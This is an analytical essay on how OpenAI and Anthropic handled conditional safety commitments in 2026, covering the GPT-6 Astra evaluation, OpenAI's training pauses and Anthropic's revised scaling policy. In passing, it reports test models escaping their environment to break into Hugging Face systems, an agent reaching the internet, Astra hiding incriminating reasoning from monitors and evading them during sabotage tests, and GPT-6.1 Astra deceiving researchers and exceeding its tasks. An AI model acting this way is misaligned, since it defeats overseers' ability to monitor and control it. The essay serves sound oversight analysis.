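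An evaluation postponed the release, by several weeks according to SiliconANGLE. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact delay because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, but it can hardly have been longer than the 27 days between the first warning and the release.

It is less clear whether the rule about halting was triggered. The rule applied to models that had reached the Critical level, and in early August OpenAI had not decided that Astra had. By the time it did, it had put stricter standards in place and, on August 28, restarted its largest training run. Read literally, the duty to halt may never have applied to Astra. OpenAI went further than this reading required by starting to pause work before it was sure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

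In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also forecast that it would update the document before any model became Critical. On August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision.

### Whether Astra was ready for release

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model at the Critical level if OpenAI judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no number for "sufficiently". This is more permissive than Axios's description in December 2025, which called Critical the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly.

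OpenAI reported some good safety results for Astra. On its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and tempted them to attack the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

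A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation overstates the danger to the public, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defenses, including classifiers and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. But it shows why the company could not rely on refusals alone.

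One of those other defenses, OpenAI's monitoring of its models, had become weaker. The monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely to break rules in the first place, which may be true, but the monitors are meant to catch the cases in which it does break them.

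### Which halts followed a test

The record for August is confusing because OpenAI was also dealing with an accident. In July it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

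On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. That statement cited both the break-in and the Astra evaluation, but OpenAI's September statement linked the pause to the break-in and the need for stronger research systems. The Associated Press likewise dates OpenAI's first halt to July (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If that is right, the two-week pause began before OpenAI had concluded anything about Astra, so the evaluation can't have started it.

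OpenAI made it harder to tell what caused its decisions. On the day it disclosed the pause, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune (2026) reported. Still, its statements are detailed enough to show what prompted most of its decisions.

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Resumed one at a time under new controls |
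| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| Its largest reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the Astra evaluation | Until August 28 |
| Work on Astra below the new security standard | The Astra evaluation | From August 7, with some still paused on August 18 |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | The Astra evaluation | At most about 27 days |
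| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reaching the internet | The affected run from September 20 and the rest from about September 25, until October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's behavior | Apparently for good |

A capability evaluation did lead to the two-week pause, but only because it caused the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because the testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Testing such a version gives more informative results but is also more dangerous. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

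The September pause also followed an accident. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. The company stopped that run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon connects the halt with a separate disclosure, made hours earlier, that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. OpenAI's report gives the training-run incident as the reason.

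According to that report, OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The incident exposed a gap in the network controls that this argument relied on, so the company stopped without anyone having to estimate how capable the model was. Checking whether an assumption like this still holds is much easier than checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a company could promise in advance to halt whenever one fails. OpenAI does not seem to have made that promise publicly before September, and it decided on the wider halt after the incident.

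While the pause was still in force, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behavior. In internal tests, it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

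Beaumont called this a delay, while Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The next Astra model OpenAI released, in November, was GPT-6.2, which suggests the newspapers were right.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test can lead a company to block a release. But the tests it failed measured its behavior rather than its capabilities, and OpenAI has not published the passing threshold. OpenAI also gave up less by blocking this model than it would have by blocking GPT-6 Astra. It lost an upgrade but kept its main product, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure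 to show restraint.

### Why companies "cannot rule out" danger

Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Astra all got safeguards before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous, partly because a test that doesn't find an ability can't easily rule it out. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find better ways of drawing them out.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 70 percent of a set of realistic attacks, and tests may understate its ability by up to 20 points. A score below 50 rules out the danger, a score of 70 or more confirms it, and a score in between is inconclusive. If each new model scores 5 points more than the last, four models in a row will have inconclusive scores of 50, 55, 60 and 65.

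In biology, the period between being unable to rule out a dangerous capability and confirming it could last indefinitely, because nobody can run the real experiment. Hacking is easier to test, because testers can let the model attack a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. This is probably why OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level to declaring that it had.

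Another, less technical reason is that "we cannot rule it out" is easier for a company to publish than "we have built something dangerous". The first statement justifies the extra safeguards and makes the company look careful, while leaving open the possibility that nothing is wrong.

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in hacking. It released the first model it treated this way in February 2026. This is sensible preparation, but if a company presumes that every new model has reached a level, outsiders can no longer watch for when one does.

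In effect, a company has to show that a model falls short of the capability threshold or else apply the safeguards meant for models that reach it. As a result, safeguards now arrive earlier than they would if companies waited for proof that a model had reached the threshold.

Inconclusive evaluations weaken the case for a pause. Skeptics were supposed to accept conditional commitments because a pause would come only after a test had shown danger, and they can reasonably say that an inconclusive result does not show it. Supporters also hoped that a crossed threshold would alarm governments and rival companies, but it is hard to alarm them with a finding that has no clear date and may turn out to be wrong.

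On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its threshold. In the same post, it said it had strengthened the safeguards and planned to release the model soon. An official who learned of the danger from that post had two days to form an opinion before the release.

### Rules and discretion

One test of whether written commitments decide what companies do is whether companies in similar situations respond alike and do roughly what their rules require. OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently in August 2026, after models from both had recently broken into outside systems during tests. Fortune (2026) found the companies' explanations similar, since both pointed to training their models by trial and error. OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next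 Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic had also halted some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, but this did not become public until September. The two companies had behaved more alike than their public statements suggested, and outsiders could not tell from those statements which of them was pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

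The written rules seem to have had the most influence where they called for protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew what protections a model near their biology thresholds needed, and they put them in place. OpenAI's rules for Critical models also shaped what it did with Astra, even though the company had not determined whether those rules applied.

The rules explain much less about the halts. The longest delay was for Mythos, the broadest halt was in September, and the only model that a company seems to have blocked outright was GPT-6.1 Astra. No published capability threshold required any of the three. In each case the company was more careful than its written commitments required, which is to its credit, but it could also have decided otherwise without breaking a promise.

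Supporters of conditional commitments reply, with good reason, that a company using its discretion still needs evidence and standards to judge by. OpenAI was testing Astra for hacking ability in August because its framework required it, and it had a definition of Critical to compare the results with. Its staff had been through a smaller version of the same exercise with biology a year before. Without any of this, the company might have noticed the problem later or argued for longer about what to do. I see no way to test this from outside the company, but it is plausible, and it is a more modest claim than the one supporters made in 2023.

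Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that outside experts who commented on the slowdown mostly welcomed it. John Strand, who owns a security company, was less impressed, pointing out that AI companies had been warning everyone else about the need for safeguards for more than a year without adding them themselves. OpenAI conceded in its August statement that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools, which partly supports his criticism. Nick Mo, who runs another security company, instead argued that restricting the best models mainly hampers legitimate customers, because attackers can already download models with their safeguards stripped out.

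The most important prediction from supporters of working with frontier companies was that a company would stop developing or releasing a model that crossed its threshold without the required safeguards. After Astra, that prediction has partly held. OpenAI stopped some of the work for weeks because of a provisional finding, at what it called "great cost". But some work continued, and the people who would profit from the release decided when the safeguards were good enough.

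The 2024 plan relied on pauses to give researchers time to learn how to align much more powerful models. But OpenAI spent most of its pauses isolating its research systems and extending its monitoring, which it needed to do before it could safely continue. It also improved its alignment training, but a few weeks is very little time for the research the plan required.

The skeptics also had a stronger complaint, that no company had ever had to change course because of an outsider's evaluation. These cases don't refute it. OpenAI itself ran the decisive tests of Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. It promised to let government agencies and safety organizations test Astra, but it did not say that any of them could stop the release, and under its framework its leaders make the final decision. OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the White House of the Astra delay, an official told Axios.

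## Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

In August 2026, OpenAI had a rule about halting work on a model like Astra, though it was unclear whether the rule applied. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause six months earlier. It had been loosening the promise's terms since 2024, changing the tests that could trigger a pause, the safeguards it needed to avoid one, and the exceptions.

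### The promise from 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, it did not mention waiting for others. In a statement for the British government, it described the policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting".

Anthropic set a model's safety level by how much danger the model added to what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, because including them would have let each company use the last dangerous release to justify the next. Anthropic wrote that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

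The policy allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help with the defense. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as it could. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and expected most changes to the policy to be small.

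Version 2 followed in October 2024. Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2 did keep this commitment, but it loosened the rules around it. According to the changelog Anthropic later published, full rounds of testing would now come every six months instead of every three. The new version also dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin. A model that showed early signs of copying itself would now lead to further study instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

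Anthropic had good reasons for some of these changes. It had found that the three-month schedule led to rushed tests, and that nobody knew enough to calculate a precise margin. It also replaced its list of fixed tests with a duty to argue that each model was far enough from the danger level. This duty could be stricter than the tests if the company argued honestly, but it gave outsiders less to check.

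Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had not fully followed the first version. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking.

Version 2 also had a much wider exception. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

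In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The pause depended on that promise. Version 2.1 of its policy replaced it with a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, because dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic added some new thresholds, but Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. This made a promise to wait for those safeguards hard to enforce.

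The next change came just before Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard for the first time. The standard's security requirements had explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats they covered, a "highly sophisticated" employee recruited or coerced by a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders compromised by a state and all other sophisticated insiders. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

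Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every question than through theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. The argument is plausible, but the timing was bad. Holden Karnofsky later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff had disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

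If those employees were right, Anthropic was close to the situation that was supposed to trigger a pause, in which a model needed ASL-3 security and the company's security fell short. Anthropic narrowed the standard and released the model. This was the nearest the commitment came to being tested, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic evaded a pause, because outsiders cannot tell whether its security would have met the old wording.

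### What replaced it

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do by itself. One set of industry recommendations applies to any company with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that the company make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive and hackers backed by a leading state, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. The company should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe acting on its own.

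But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan for the same threshold is to finish ambitious security research projects, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behavior systematically and publish what it finds. It also promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, so it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Many of these plans appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky admits that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training. He still expects realistic goals to work better, and compares the effect to a runner going faster when chasing a personal record than a world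 record.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The report must explain whether the benefits of continuing justify the danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is strong enough. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. By disclosing the risk and getting these approvals, Anthropic can now continue in cases where the old policy called for a pause.

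Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. No model met the threshold in February, but Anthropic was already trying out such reviews voluntarily. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally start earlier, and said it doesn't in part because his team ran out of time to refine it.

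A promise to delay does survive in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
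- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These terms don't cover the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race with at least one careless rival. If four companies are close behind and only three can show that their models are safe, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Karnofsky concedes that this part of the policy mainly signals intentions. He argues that because Anthropic can't see what its rivals are doing internally, a stricter version could force it into a costly pause that nobody thought useful.

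Anthropic revised the policy several more times in 2026. According to Anthropic, version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company already is. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which gave someone other than management a way to start a review. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. None of these changes restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.4, in July, has the same main parts, including the appendix on competitors.

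### How well the reasons hold up

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, gives the fullest account. He had imagined a single threshold that models would cross before they became seriously dangerous, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Instead, there was a wide range of capability in which it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold, as the inconclusive biology tests had shown.

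The ambiguity of the test results should not have been a complete surprise. In 2023, Anthropic called its biological evaluations "fundamentally difficult" and conceded that nobody could put a firm upper limit on a model's abilities. It had set its tests to trigger early for this reason, so it could still keep its promise when results were ambiguous. But the ambiguity made a pause harder to justify to people outside the company and more likely to happen when there was no real danger.

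The commitment also made the company's own judgment less reliable. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he expected Risk Reports to be more honest once a bad finding could no longer force a pause. He may be right, but the same argument counts against almost any rule that makes a company act on its own test results, unless someone else does the testing.

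The second reason was that there was still neither agreement about the danger nor strong regulation. Anthropic's optimism was more understandable here. Karnofsky points out that the company published its first policy when hopes for regulation were near their peak, a few months after well-known researchers began warning of catastrophe and shortly before Britain's AI summit. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the company had misjudged what the environment would be like by now.

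Supporters knew how much depended on the law. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in favor of such policies, argued that voluntary action was not enough. But Anthropic did not make its promise to pause conditional on governments requiring its rivals to pause too.

Williams and Freund think that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, the company should push harder for strong rules. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to treating political will as something outside a company's control. A frontier company influences what the public thinks is possible, and Amodei has often used that influence to argue against a pause.

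A related reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic refused to solve its problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, saying that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

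Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. He did not think slowing down like this would be a good idea for Anthropic.

People had predicted this too. Karnofsky had doubted that a company could make its weights safe from governments if powerful AI arrived very soon, but he thought it was still worth starting with an agreed goal. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that the goal was unachievable and that they dismissed him for lacking expertise. More importantly, the 2023 text covered this case. Anthropic wrote that the higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and that it was therefore committing to pause if its safety work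 fell behind. So Anthropic dropped the promise in large part because it foresaw that it might have to pause.

The last reason was that if Anthropic paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This problem was the most foreseeable, since METR had described it in 2023 and proposed an exception for it. The original text left almost no room for this argument, but the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a reckless rival was about to cross a threshold. Mowshowitz observes that in 2026 Anthropic gained the freedom to cross a threshold first.

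While the evidence is ambiguous, Karnofsky expects a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks that some companies close behind would see the pause as an opportunity, and that a proposal to stop the race is more credible from a company that is winning it. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doubts that he could turn them into a reliable rule.

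A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a careful developer stops being careful if it moves as fast as a careless one to keep up. The best counterexample came a few months later, when Anthropic delayed Mythos and gave up part of its lead, although no threshold required the delay. But Anthropic was holding back a finished model, which is easier than stopping work on the next one.

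### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI added its own version of this exception, a clause about rivals, to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The table compares the clause with Anthropic's successive terms.

| Policy | What lets the company do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
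| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Admit the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing has to happen, because the strictest standard applies only if Anthropic leads or all its close rivals are careful | Explain the decision in a Risk Report, with a comparison to rivals and an account of its lobbying |

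OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI can act only after a rival's release, while Anthropic could act when it believed a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also keep better safeguards than the rival, although this requires little if the rival has hardly any.

If one company uses an exception like these to lower its requirements because of a careless rival, its next model may allow another company to do the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

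### What people had relied on

Karnofsky writes that bringing about a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. His earlier essays mostly support this claim, since they describe regulation as the aim and suggest exceptions for cases where rivals are careless.

Many other people had a different impression. One commenter, whom Mowshowitz identified as aysja, wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

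Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He also cites an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were very clear and printed in bold on the second page, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy".

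Hubinger now says he was only explaining what the limits were, not promising that they would never change. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic withdrew a promise but did not do what the promise forbade. But it explains why people felt misled by statements that were literally true.

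Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports version 3, gives the most useful testimony. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the exchange with Hubinger is a bad example, but that many employees, including himself, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgment that deserves criticism. He also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. This doesn't show how many people joined because of the policy, but an employee had little reason to concede the point if it were false.

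Some people had doubted that Anthropic would keep its commitment. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a review written before version 3 of the policy, said that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the review's author did not expect Anthropic to stop and wait until its safeguards were sufficient. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a reader of Zvi's essay reasonably asked where he had said so beforehand.

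Habryka drew the broadest conclusion, writing below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "If-then commitments are dead." He argued that the field had put most of its talent and money into this approach, that no reliable tests existed for the "if", and that the few who had tried anything like the "then" regretted it. He concluded that people should press for rules that slow AI development directly. One commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that if there was too little political will even for conditional limits, that counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause.

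"Dead" was too strong, because six months later OpenAI restricted its work on Astra after a test suggested the model might have crossed a written threshold. Habryka's claim is more accurate for the kind of commitment that mattered most to him, one that a company keeps even when it would rather not.

### Whether the new policy is more honest

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to support it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, in which case it believed it would lose its influence over safety. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company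 won't follow.

Their argument assumes that Anthropic would not have paused anyway. They already thought a pause was unlikely, so they lost less than someone who believed the promise. Even so, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the old promise made it embarrassing to release one without adequate safeguards. They also wanted Anthropic to make more promises that it could keep on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

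Karnofsky considered leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because abandoning the promise at the last moment would teach other companies that they can drop such rules as soon as they become inconvenient. Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to admit the change early. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people relied on and should face consequences for it, even if the decision was right. He thinks Anthropic should now say it "intends" to do things and stop calling them commitments.

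Habryka takes a similar position. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But if nobody blames a company for dropping a promise it should never have made, companies have no reason to be careful about what they promise.

### Broken, amended or withdrawn

"Amended" correctly describes the procedure, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, its board approved the new version, and it announced the change openly. The word also suits the May 2025 change, which narrowed the security standard. But it is too mild for the February 2026 change, because Anthropic had told readers in 2023 to expect mostly small changes, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests.

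Anthropic would have broken its commitment if a model had needed safeguards that were not ready and the company had carried on anyway. No public evidence shows that this happened under the rules in force at the time, though the events of May 2025 leave some doubt. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic broke the assurances its employees gave in conversation than that it broke the written policy. If an employee told a recruit that the company could not back out of the commitment, Anthropic broke that assurance when it withdrew the commitment.

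Anthropic withdrew its written promise before the test instead of breaking it, and that difference affects what to expect from the company next. If it had broken the promise, there would be little reason to believe anything in its current policy. A company that did not care about its own rules could have left the promise in place and ignored it when the time came, so Anthropic's effort to rewrite the policy suggests that it felt bound by the text. The rewrite also suggests that it would not have chosen to pause. Karnofsky nearly says this when he writes that he does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

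Anthropic will most likely follow its published rules while they are in force and change them when they are about to become too burdensome. Anyone relying on those rules therefore needs to know how much warning they would get of a change. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 came out on the day it took effect, although Thomas says staff had been able to follow early discussions of something like it since January 2025.

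## Whether frontier companies slowed down

A promise to pause covers one company's models, but the larger hope was that the leading companies would hold back voluntarily once the race became dangerous. OpenAI promised in 2018 to leave the race under certain conditions, and many people in AI safety believed that Anthropic would avoid leading it. In 2026, the heads of the largest companies began calling for a slowdown.

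### Early expectations of restraint

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

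This promised far more than a pause, because OpenAI would have had to let someone else build AGI first. But OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. It has never said publicly that any rival was both, so the promise remains untested. OpenAI came closest to acting on it in November 2023. Reuters reported that the board, having just dismissed Sam Altman, approached Dario Amodei about running OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, and that he declined. It is unclear whether the directors had the charter in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI greeted its own GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. If OpenAI believes it reached AGI first, the clause no longer applies.

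In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting probably put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became famous.

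That document does not commit Anthropic to staying behind. Reports of a stronger commitment come from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has said that Amodei told him the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. Other people in the field had a similar impression. But in a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. It also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

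In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Whether that "meaningfully" advanced the frontier is debatable. By 2026 there was little doubt that Anthropic meant to compete at the frontier, because Amodei was openly saying that its strategy worked best there. If Amodei did assure Moskovitz that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier, the company abandoned that assurance without announcing it. Nobody can properly assess the assurance, because no public text specifies what Anthropic promised or for how long.

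### The pace after the 2023 letter

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its open letter would have ended in late September 2023. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in that time, but that alone does not show that companies complied, because six months can be a normal gap between two models. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, though he also criticized the letter.

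The length of the tasks that models can complete is a better measure. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in March 2025 that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024.

Time horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. The comparison is rough because METR revised its test in January 2026. Opus 4.6 also reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks that took people about 70 minutes or less. Still, models improved faster after the letter than before it.

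The most detailed measurement comes from a small METR team that worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team used Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

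*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

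These figures are less certain than they look. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. But even the lowest estimate is above 1, so METR did not find a slowdown with any of its methods.

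### Why careful companies still race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple model of how teams that fear a disaster can still race toward one. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which ruins everyone.

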